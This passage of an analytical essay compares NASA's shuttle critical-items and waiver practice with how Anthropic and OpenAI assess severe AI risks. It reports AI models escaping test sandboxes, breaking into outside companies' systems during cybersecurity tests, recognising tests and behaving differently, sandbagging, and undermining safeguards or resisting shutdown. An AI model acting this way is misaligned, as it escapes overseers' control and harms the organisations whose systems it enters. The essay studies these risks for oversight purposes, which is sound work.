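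The flight record supports the council's point that critical items differed, but it is little evidence that any particular item was safe. The 56 failures involved different parts. Even if they had all been alike, 56 failures without a loss could not rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a chance of disaster of about 5 percent per failure. With more than two failures per flight, that would be an alarming risk. NASA had already taken false reassurance from this kind of evidence when shuttles returned safely with eroded O-rings before the loss of Challenger.

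The council wanted statisticians to combine data on partial failures and wear with engineering models of how parts fail, and to state how uncertain the results were. It did not propose ranking items by the number of near misses. Its report included an analysis of O-ring damage and temperature that showed how uncertain the extrapolation to a cold launch was. The council also warned NASA not to put numerical analysis above sound technical judgment.

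Unlike ranking, equal treatment had the advantage of not depending on anyone's opinion about likelihood. A ranking drawn up in 1983 from managers' opinions might well have put the booster joint near the bottom. But equal treatment had not protected the joint either, and managers still relied on such opinions when they informally ranked the items to decide which to fix before the next flight. A formal ranking would at least have put their reasons on paper, where an engineer with contrary data could challenge them.

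The council recommended that NASA include both likelihoods in its formal criteria for waivers and rewrite the definitions of criticality to reflect them. Top managers would then concentrate on the highest-priority items and leave the rest to lower levels of the program.

### NASA's ranking procedure

At the council's urging, NASA developed and tested several ways of ranking the list. It chose a procedure called Critical Item Risk Assessment (CIRA) and issued instructions for it on June 19, 1987. For each item, analysts judged how much of a threat each of several risk factors posed. They used some reliability and test data, but the method was qualitative and did not require them to calculate a probability.

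The National Research Council was concerned that the measures of risk and probability were ambiguous. If a scale uses a word such as "unlikely" without a number, one engineer may apply it to a failure expected once in a hundred flights and another to one expected once in a million. The two items then look equally safe in the ranking. The council saw some promise in the procedure because NASA could replace the judgments with numbers as those were developed.

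The council objected more strongly to how NASA planned to use the results. Under a memo of July 21, 1987, each project manager would rank the project's critical items after finishing the re-review and presenting the list to the project's control board. Two weeks before the Design Certification Review, held three months before launch, the manager would send the program's deputy director the 20 items that "represent the greatest risk to the program". The deputy director would then compile and distribute a report. This work would run alongside preparations for the next flight, STS-26, and might not affect them. For later missions, NASA might choose "an alternate course of action". The council concluded that the plan did not reflect a serious concern for ranking.

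The schedule supports that conclusion. All the waiver decisions were due by the Design Certification Review, so a ranking that arrived two weeks before the review could do little to direct the boards' attention as they made those decisions.

The limit of 20 items per project created another problem. The re-review divided the shuttle into five pieces of hardware, counting the booster's motor separately from the rest of the booster. If each piece had its own list of 20, the report would cover 100 items, or about 2 percent of the total. But the managers would have chosen them project by project. The twenty-first item on the engines could easily be more dangerous than the first on the external tank, and no one could tell without a common scale.

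### How the boards approved waivers

Members of the council's committee attended the reviews at which NASA's control boards considered the items. The boards discussed the items at length, but the committee saw no formal step at which a board approved or rejected a waiver. A waiver was approved unless the discussion produced an action item (a task for someone to follow up). NASA told the committee that these approvals appeared in the minutes.

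NASA's managers replied that the project engineers and their contractors had to prove that a rationale was strong enough. The National Research Council agreed that engineering judgment was crucial but thought it too vulnerable to lapses of attention, gaps in knowledge and outside pressure to be the only basis for a decision. Many of the rationales it reviewed did not define the real margin against failure, and none gave a numerical probability. When engineers fixed a design, NASA accepted the new version without comparing its risk with that of the old one.

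The council also found no independent, detailed assessment of the rationales, without which the burden of proof meant little. NASA's safety offices collected, checked and passed on the data, while the engineers who had designed a part generally wrote the argument for keeping it. The council suspected that the large number of boards and panels encouraged "collective responsibility", in which individuals deferred to the process and paid too little attention to their own part in the decision. It recommended that NASA's administrator specify, by name and position, who was responsible for each final decision.

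Waivers were common elsewhere in the program too. On average, NASA waived two of the conditions required for liftoff at each launch. The council proposed putting most of these conditions on a list that nobody could waive. It did not propose this for critical items, and doing so would have grounded the shuttle, because many of those items had no practical replacement.

### Whether the list led to redesign

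Shortly after the Challenger accident, groups from across NASA, including the design centers and the astronaut office, gave the program's director lists of Criticality 1 and 1R items they thought needed attention. A board of senior managers selected 90 of these for redesign, testing or analysis before the next flight, and the number of mandatory changes later grew to 159.

The managers chose the original 90 changes without formal reference to the failure analysis. The National Research Council examined the recorded sources of the changes and found that only 1 of 23 on the main engines and 4 of 48 on the orbiter came from the failure analysis, the list or the hazard analysis. Most of the mandatory changes addressed longstanding concerns from flight experience and engineering analysis. NASA and contractor staff said the grounding had given them a chance to deal with hazards that were already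 "in the mill".

These figures probably understate the list's influence. They record where a proposal for a change originated, and a Criticality 1 rating could have helped a proposal from another source get approved. But the figures also mean that NASA knew about most of these dangers before the accident, had given them its most serious ratings, and kept flying without making the changes until the accident led to a long grounding.

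NASA replied that the failure analysis was mainly a design tool, which engineers had used in the shuttle's early design reviews. It saw the re-review as a check on a finished design and took the small number of new critical items as confirmation that the design had been strong from the start. NASA added that engineering changes went through the same control boards that reviewed the list, and that the process would not end until the last change had gone through a failure analysis.

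A review could have found few new critical items even though the list almost doubled, if the counting rules caused most of the increase. In that case, most of the added entries gave the boards more waivers to consider without identifying new dangers. The autopilot button shows that the re-review could also identify a new danger.

The council accepted NASA's explanation but concluded from it that NASA might have overemphasized the importance of the re-review while paying too little attention to its results. NASA had originally scheduled the first flight for about six months after the re-review was due to finish, apparently assuming that the review would not lead to any substantial redesign. The analysts were also working on a "moving target", because engineers kept changing the hardware during the analysis.

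NASA's description of the list as a design tool was also becoming out of date. After Challenger, the agency began using the list to decide what technicians should inspect and maintain, to judge whether repairs had worked and to track trends in failures. Because a document that guides maintenance has to change with the hardware, the new instructions required a project to resubmit an entry whenever a change to the item or its analysis could affect the rationale. The rationale also had to include changes to tests and crew procedures. When the council's committee asked NASA and contractor staff about these rules, some were unsure of them and others had not heard of them. Many regarded updates as routine bookkeeping.

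### The list in 2003

Columbia broke apart on February 1, 2003, as it returned from orbit. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from the external tank had struck the front edge of its left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reports that the list then contained 5,396 entries, of which 4,222 were Criticality 1 or 1R, and that 3,233 of those had waivers. More than 36 percent of the waivers, or at least 1,160, had gone ten years without review.

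The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used the number of critical items and waivers to represent risk, and concluded that risk had "grown substantially". The totals do not support this conclusion, because the count of Criticality 1 and 1R items was about 10 percent lower in 2003 than in NASA's 1987 estimate. It had grown only relative to the 2,369 items on the list before Challenger, which analysts had counted under different rules. The decline since 1987 is equally weak evidence that the shuttle had become safer.

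The age of the waivers matters more. Some of the old rationales may still have been sound, especially for parts whose design and record had not changed. But the vehicles had aged and flown many more missions, and nobody could know which rationales still held without rereading them. The investigators called the backlog a sign that NASA was not aggressively monitoring changes in risk. Such a backlog would also be expected if staff still regarded updates as bookkeeping.

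In 1987 NASA was building a computer system to bring together problem reports, hazard data and the status of critical items, so that managers preparing for a launch could see the shuttle's problems almost as they arose. By 2003 the system had a web version, but safety managers complained that it was slow and cumbersome. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, only the most expert users could use the section on waivers effectively.

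NASA also still lacked the means to compare critical items across the whole vehicle. The investigators found no quantitative, program-wide database of risks. No single office or person in program management was responsible for an integrated risk assessment above the subsystem level. The council had asked for both kinds of analysis 15 years earlier.

Money also limited what NASA could redesign. In 2000 NASA presented Congress with a program of safety upgrades that included better tires for the main landing gear and work on the power units that steered the boosters. With a few exceptions, NASA deferred the upgrades or did not approve them.

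The investigators also examined the evidence behind the bolt catchers, a Criticality 1 subsystem meant to trap fragments of the bolts that release the boosters from the tank. According to the findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now, NASA had certified the catchers on Columbia's last flight by extrapolating from the original tests of similar but not identical catchers. Nobody had tested the flight hardware. When the investigators had a small sample tested, the catchers did not have the required safety margin of 1.4. Like the booster joint, whose rationale cited tests of the Titan III, the catchers had the most serious criticality rating, yet NASA accepted them for flight based on tests of different hardware. They did not cause the loss of Columbia.

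### The hazard report on debris

The Critical Items List included the thermal protection system, the tiles and panels that shield the orbiter from the heat of re-entry, but the fail-safe requirement exempted it. Spaceflight Now describes it as one of three shuttle systems that had no backup and did not count as fail-safe, so the crew's safety depended on preventing damage to it. A booster joint without a backup seal, by contrast, violated the requirement and needed a waiver.

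According to *Decision Making at NASA*, a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, parts of the shuttle's heat shield were so fragile that light pressure from a thumbnail would mark them. The shuttle's early designers were extremely concerned about debris, and NASA's original specification prohibited the external tank from shedding any foam.

The tank shed foam even though the design goal of no shedding was still in force. Across the fleet, foam left an average of about 30 marks more than an inch wide on the tiles per mission, Spaceflight Now reported after the accident. Managers had come to accept some damage as normal.

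NASA had also recorded its analysis of the danger from debris strikes in Hazard Report #37. Contractors and NASA centers were supposed to check before each mission that all such reports were current and technically correct. Managers then used the reports to evaluate risk and justify the flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged Hazard Report #37 "ineffectual as a decision aid".

Managers had a clear occasion to question the hazard report in October 2002, when a large piece of foam came off the tank during STS-112 and hit one of the boosters. The foam came from the bipod ramp, the same part of the tank that later shed the foam that hit Columbia. At the readiness review for the next flight, STS-113, managers justified the launch by restating earlier assessments of foam loss, and nobody challenged the hazard report. Nobody discussed the STS-112 strike at the readiness review for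 Columbia. After foam hit Columbia, the head of the team managing the mission looked up the reasoning that had cleared STS-113 for launch and called it "lousy" in an email.

Other hazard reports had similar weaknesses. The investigators found many with subjective wording such as "believed", or in which a hazard was called an accepted risk "based on experience from previous flights". Nobody could tell from a series of safe landings why foam came off or how hard an impact the wing could survive. The investigators were the first to properly test the panels on the wing's edge against such an impact, after the accident.

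Hazard analysis had also long been weak. In 1988 the National Research Council found that engineers often copied the retention rationale from the Critical Items List into the hazard report, where it became the basis for accepting the hazard. Some hazard analyses, including the one for the large valves between the external tank and the orbiter, went years without an update, even when the design had changed or the hardware had failed dangerously.

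Foam was particularly hard to analyze part by part because it came from one element of the shuttle and damaged another. An analyst studying the tank could treat the loss of a piece of foam as minor, since the tank would still work without it, while an analyst studying the wing would start with a broken panel. An integrated hazard analysis was meant to connect the two. From 2001, however, the program no longer required Boeing, which did the hazard analyses, to consider the shuttle as a whole, and Boeing analyzed only the subsystems.

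According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a foam strike entered the problem-reporting database only if NASA had declared it an in-flight anomaly, so an engineer who searched the database would have seen only part of the trend. Marshall had similarly failed to log the deep O-ring erosion of 1981 in its own system.

During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for images of the orbiter to assess the damage, and shuttle program managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the crew was in danger without the images that might have proved it. The investigators considered this backwards for a safety organization, because the people who wanted to carry on should have had to show that it was safe. In the 1980s NASA's managers had told the council that engineers had to prove a critical item was safe enough to keep, but by 2003, at least in this case, the burden of proof had moved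 to the people raising the alarm.

The two inquiries disagreed about who should have the power to accept such risks. The National Research Council wanted program managers to keep that responsibility, with better criteria and numerical estimates from a stronger safety staff. It argued that only the managers could weigh the program's goals against its risks and had the means to control both. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted an independent technical authority to set the requirements and decide on waivers, because program managers also had to meet budgets and schedules. It pointed to the Navy's submarine safety program, where a program manager could not adjust a requirement without approval from the organization that owned it.

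The history of foam strikes supports the second view, because managers already had a clear written requirement and flew for years without meeting it. Better criteria would have had little effect if the same managers could set them aside. But an independent authority would also have needed evidence about how much damage the wing could take, and nobody had collected it.

After the loss of Columbia, NASA committed to all the investigators' recommendations for returning to flight. A commentary published by SpaceRef later argued that this might have been a mistake, because NASA should first have compared the recommendations with its long-standing list of hardware risks and the upgrades already in progress. After Challenger, NASA had also chosen most of its repairs before the review of the list was finished.

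## Anthropic's capability assessments and risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has to decide whether to release models that could do serious harm. It explains its decisions in a system card for each new model and in risk reports on its models as a group, published in February and August 2026. The risk reports are part of version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for severe risks. That version dropped an earlier commitment to pause when safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, values the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

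Anthropic sells its largest models in two versions. Fable is for general use, and Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted customers. Opus is a smaller, cheaper line. The newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*.

### The chemical and biological weapons thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 defines two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose talent is the main constraint on developing a new weapon.

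Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about that model, largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the tests, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2.

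The card for Mythos 5.2 describes one of the tests in more detail, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes the results. Experts used the model on one of two research tasks, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. The tasks were presumably harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5.

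The quality of the work was much less impressive. No team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. It concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and running analyses but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

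It is unclear what result would have changed the verdict. The Opus 5.5 card implies that a model without the disqualifying weaknesses would reach CB-2, but it gives no score at which a weakness stops being disqualifying. thezvi agrees with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but wants to know how high the numbers would have had to be to change it, and doubts that the method will give advance warning of a model that crosses the threshold. NASA's Criticality 1 classifications were easier to dispute, because an engineer could show that an item belonged in that category by tracing a single failure to the loss of the vehicle, as the McDonnell Douglas team did with the autopilot button.

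Anthropic had also changed the definition of CB-2 in its Responsible Scaling Policy between the February and August risk reports. The threshold used to cover models that significantly help attackers and now covers only those that functionally replace scarce human expertise, according to the Russian news article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), which calls the change a relaxation. The new definition focuses on the obstacle that Anthropic thinks matters most. But 27 of 32 experts said they needed the model to finish in time, which is evidence of significant help even if the model could not have replaced them. The verdict would probably have been harder to defend under the old definition.

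Anthropic made the decision itself. The summary of the Mythos 5.1 card words the verdict as "we judge" and does not name a responsible official, whereas a NASA waiver carried a signature.

Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 between the two thresholds, so it released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, automated filters that check requests and answers. In Fable 5.2, they block most biology research tasks and pass the requests to an older model, Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organizations with a legitimate need can apply for access to Mythos. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust.

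### The threshold for automated research

One of the conditions in Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress. The Opus 5.5 card reports that the model was far from able to substitute for the company's researchers and engineers, and that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI.

Outsiders can dispute a verdict when they have a number to check. When Anthropic said that using Mythos 5.2 internally did not double its progress, thezvi pointed to an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. The figure was 2 or more in 32 of 100 reruns of the calculation. On that evidence, a doubling was less likely than not, but Anthropic could hardly rule it out.

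The threshold applies if Anthropic observes the acceleration or expects it. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, the company disclosed in an update to its stock-market filing that it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. thezvi argues that the current model had already crossed the threshold.

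In its February report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model was very low. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. In May, METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

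METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR could accept the risk rating while doubting the threshold verdict because a model can cross the threshold without posing a high catastrophic risk. NASA made a similar distinction when it gave the booster joint its most serious rating and then argued that the joint was safe enough to fly.

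### The argument about misalignment

The August risk report is 186 pages long and assesses four dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cyberattacks are not among the core threats.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks down the misalignment threat by how the harm would happen:

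- Anthropic's own use of a model leads to harm that people could still reverse.
- Anthropic's own use of a model leads to irreversible harm.
- A model quietly does worse work than it could across many tasks, which the report calls "diffuse sandbagging".
- Customers' use of a model leads to harm, which Anthropic considers less likely than harm from its own use.
- Someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model.

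The argument that the combined risk is low rests on eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about should cause little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed, and that affects a model's behavior everywhere ("pervasive"), is very unlikely.
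4. Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed, and that appears only in certain contexts, should cause little harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from pervasive misalignment.
7. The analysis of possible threats is sufficient.
8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

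Claim 3 is especially important because Claim 6 is weakly worded. If a model were misaligned everywhere, Anthropic would have only moderate confidence that it could prevent a catastrophe, so the argument depends heavily on no such model existing.

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence. Experience with its earlier models suggests that hidden, pervasive misalignment is unlikely. Experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior suggest that it is somewhat unlikely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February used similar work to argue that subtly misaligned models are difficult to produce. The current models' training is also somewhat unlikely to have caused such misalignment. Finally, the alignment assessment, in which Anthropic tests a model for signs of misalignment, is evidence that it is unlikely.

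Anthropic concludes from these four lines of evidence that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", a stronger conclusion than any one of them supports alone. Several pieces of moderate evidence can justify a strong conclusion only if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that a model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each, so good test results are weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. This would directly undermine the alignment assessment, as well as the evidence from earlier models to the extent that Anthropic judged them by similar tests. NASA used Screen C to catch the same kind of shared weakness in backup hardware.

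The argument was harder to support in the Mythos 5.2 card. According to thezvi, Anthropic found stronger covert capabilities, though not strong enough to overturn Claim 1. It also acknowledged that the model's greater abilities weakened the alignment assessment and therefore the support for Claims 3 and 4. Anthropic kept both claims because it considered them "overdetermined", meaning that the other evidence was enough to support them. This reasoning holds only if the other evidence does not depend on the same tests.

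Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, and that Anthropic said this made their real-world behavior harder to predict.

Anthropic ran more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to isolate the model), most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of them, down from 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. Some of the improvement could be because the model suspected it was being tested and behaved better. But Opus 5.5 voiced such suspicions less often and had a similar rate of 3.3 percent, so suspicion is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

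### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the overall misalignment risk "very low" until the summer of 2026, though it had started to qualify the rating. In February, it described the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In April, it kept the rating for Mythos Preview but judged the risk higher than for previous models (*Alignment Risk Update*, 2026).

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, Anthropic based the model's rating on a comparison with Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying alignment properties.

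The rating rose to "low" three weeks later, in the risk report of August 14. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, and the Mythos 5.1 card of September 1 attributes it to "increased uncertainty" after them. The Opus 5.5 card of September 22 states that the assessment "remains" low, so the change came before Opus 5.5 and did not result from its tests.

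In the incidents, Claude models gained access to outside companies' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed three of them on July 30, six days after publishing the Opus 5 card. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth, which the company found later. It occurred in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic rated in February.

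Anthropic had learned something new about models it had already assessed. The August report says the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Similarly, NASA changed the booster joint's rating in 1982 because engineers had revised their view of its backup seal, though the joint itself was the same.

The July and September ratings both concern harm from misaligned models, but they measure slightly different things. The Opus 5 card rated a single model by comparing it with Fable 5, while the Opus 5.5 card repeated a general assessment from the August report, which focused on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic had also reorganized its analysis since February, when it called the threat "sabotage" and supported its rating with a different set of claims.

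Anthropic had become less sure about its models in general, and the same doubts apply to Opus 5. The two cards therefore do not show that Opus 5.5 is more dangerous than Opus 5.

### How the reports compare with a retention rationale

Anthropic's risk report covers far more than a NASA retention rationale, which dealt with one failure of one part. An advantage of this wider scope is that one argument can cover a model's behavior, the people using it and the systems monitoring it. NASA's part-by-part analysis missed dangers that involved more than one part, such as foam strikes.

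The wider scope also makes it easier to apply one model's verdict to the next. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having reached every capability threshold that earlier models had reached. Because Opus 5 and Mythos had similar capabilities, Anthropic also treated Opus 5 as falling short of the thresholds Mythos had not reached. NASA similarly cited the Titan III's record to defend the shuttle's booster joint. Anthropic's practice is safer in one respect, because it also tested the new model, but any error in the assessment of Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

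A broad argument can also hide the failure of a single safeguard. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons were not working on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 vetted contractors had 133 million conversations there, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*. A setting meant only for Anthropic's staff had turned off the blocking and the logging, so the monitoring systems never received the conversations.

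After finding the problem, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the conversations and flagged 1,197, including 757 from its own teams. It found no clear malicious use, but said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems existed. The article links the gap to the higher misalignment rating, although Anthropic's own explanation concerns the cybersecurity incidents.

The February report was published while the classifiers were still off, and it did not cover the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The August report disclosed the failure and, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), retroactively raised the rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that safety reports rarely correct earlier ones.

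The August report handles contrary evidence clearly better than the booster joint's rationale, which left out the O-ring erosion. It also lists four ways its misalignment argument could be wrong, whereas NASA board members had no such list to work from. Anthropic warns that models may recognize tests more often than expected, that their covert abilities may be stronger than it believes, that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

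Anthropic writes the case for its own models, as NASA's design engineers generally did for their own parts. But outsiders have reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's risk reports, whereas the National Research Council found no independent, detailed assessment of NASA's rationales. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, has had the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's policy change log. thezvi noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

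Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the report's misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes METR's position as questioning the method while agreeing that the risk is low. METR had extensive access to private data for its later review of automated research, which makes its agreement that the risk was low more persuasive in that case.

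Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to assess the report's honesty. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, the model's review described the report as mostly candid but raised three objections: one section was more reassuring than the full record justified, a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and the report left out the most informative incident. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair.

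Praise from a model covered by the report is weak evidence. The objections are more useful because anyone with access to the internal records can check them. The omission of the incident is serious because outside readers cannot judge how much it would have changed the argument.

Anthropic updates its case far more often than NASA, which left many waivers unreviewed for a decade. Each new system card explains how the model affects the existing case, and Anthropic published the full report twice within six months. But thezvi worries that when each card considers only what has changed since the last one, Anthropic could dismiss a series of small changes one by one and keep relying on the case after it is no longer credible.

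A change in settings can also invalidate the argument, as a new model can. The classifiers on the contractors' platforms stopped working because someone applied a staff-only setting there, and the problem was missing from the February report. If Anthropic's safeguards had been under a rule like NASA's resubmission rule after Challenger, that change would have required a review, provided the person making it knew the setting turned off the classifiers.

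## OpenAI's tracked categories and the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI keeps a short list of dangerous abilities and tests its new models for them. In July 2026, during one of these tests, its AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hacking was on the list, but the rules attached to it did not clearly apply to a model still being tested.

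### How a danger gets onto the list

The rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from April 15, 2025. It covers only "severe harm", which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An ability becomes a "tracked category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a path by which the most advanced AI would lead to severe harm.
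2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: there is a plausible account of how the ability would do harm on the scale above.
4. Net new: nobody could do the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with older tools such as those of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to stop it.

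Three abilities meet all five: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research.

NASA's failure analysis had no equivalent of the second criterion. A part with a catastrophic failure mode received its rating whether or not anyone could test for the failure. The AI commentator thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific dangers that the company can name and measure. A danger without a good test can be just as deadly. But a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. OpenAI also did not ignore everything that failed the criteria.

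It put five other abilities into "research categories":

- Long-range autonomy: carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.
- Sandbagging: performing differently in tests than in real use, which makes the tests invalid.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation: surviving, copying itself, acquiring resources and resisting shutdown.
- Undermining safeguards: deceiving overseers, for example, or sabotaging the code that restrains the model.
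- Nuclear and radiological: helping someone create such a threat.

For the research categories, OpenAI promises to study how the harm could happen, develop better tests, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. These categories have no High or Critical level, so a model cannot trigger a halt by reaching a threshold in one of them. They can still affect a release indirectly. For example, if a model is High or Critical in a tracked category and OpenAI finds that it can undermine safeguards, the argument for its safeguards must still be sound given that ability.

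The 2025 revision moved some dangers down the list. OpenAI split "model autonomy", which it had previously tracked, and kept only self-improvement as a tracked category because it judged that its accounts of how the other forms of autonomy could cause harm were not mature enough. It moved nuclear risk to the research group partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It removed persuasion from the framework because it thought persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm, and it handled persuasion through other policies. An ability's place on the list therefore depends partly on how well OpenAI understands it, as well as on how much harm it could do.

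### High, Critical and the decision to release

Each tracked category has two thresholds:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives meaningful help to someone with basic training in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
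| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

A High model significantly increases an existing danger and needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger and also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

OpenAI first runs automated tests with preset scores that suggest a model has reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper study before it judges whether the model has reached the threshold. A separate Safeguards Report identifies the ways the harm could happen, matches each with safeguards, and assesses the remaining risk. The Safeguards Report is the part of OpenAI's procedure closest to NASA's retention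 rationale. Hoskins and Finnegan's booster valve entry similarly matched causes with preventive measures.

The group then makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. Leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without them.

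OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, but it doesn't quantify that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, argues that without a stated level of assurance the framework is not much of a commitment. The National Research Council similarly criticized NASA's waivers for having few formal criteria.

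### Astra's cybersecurity rating

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex and applied the rating as a precaution. It later rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High too. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level for its upcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all agentic uses of the model.

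The rating became definite on September 1. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another benchmark from 20 more recent ones. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it and found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

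OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced cybersecurity functions, and wider access for defenders was to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

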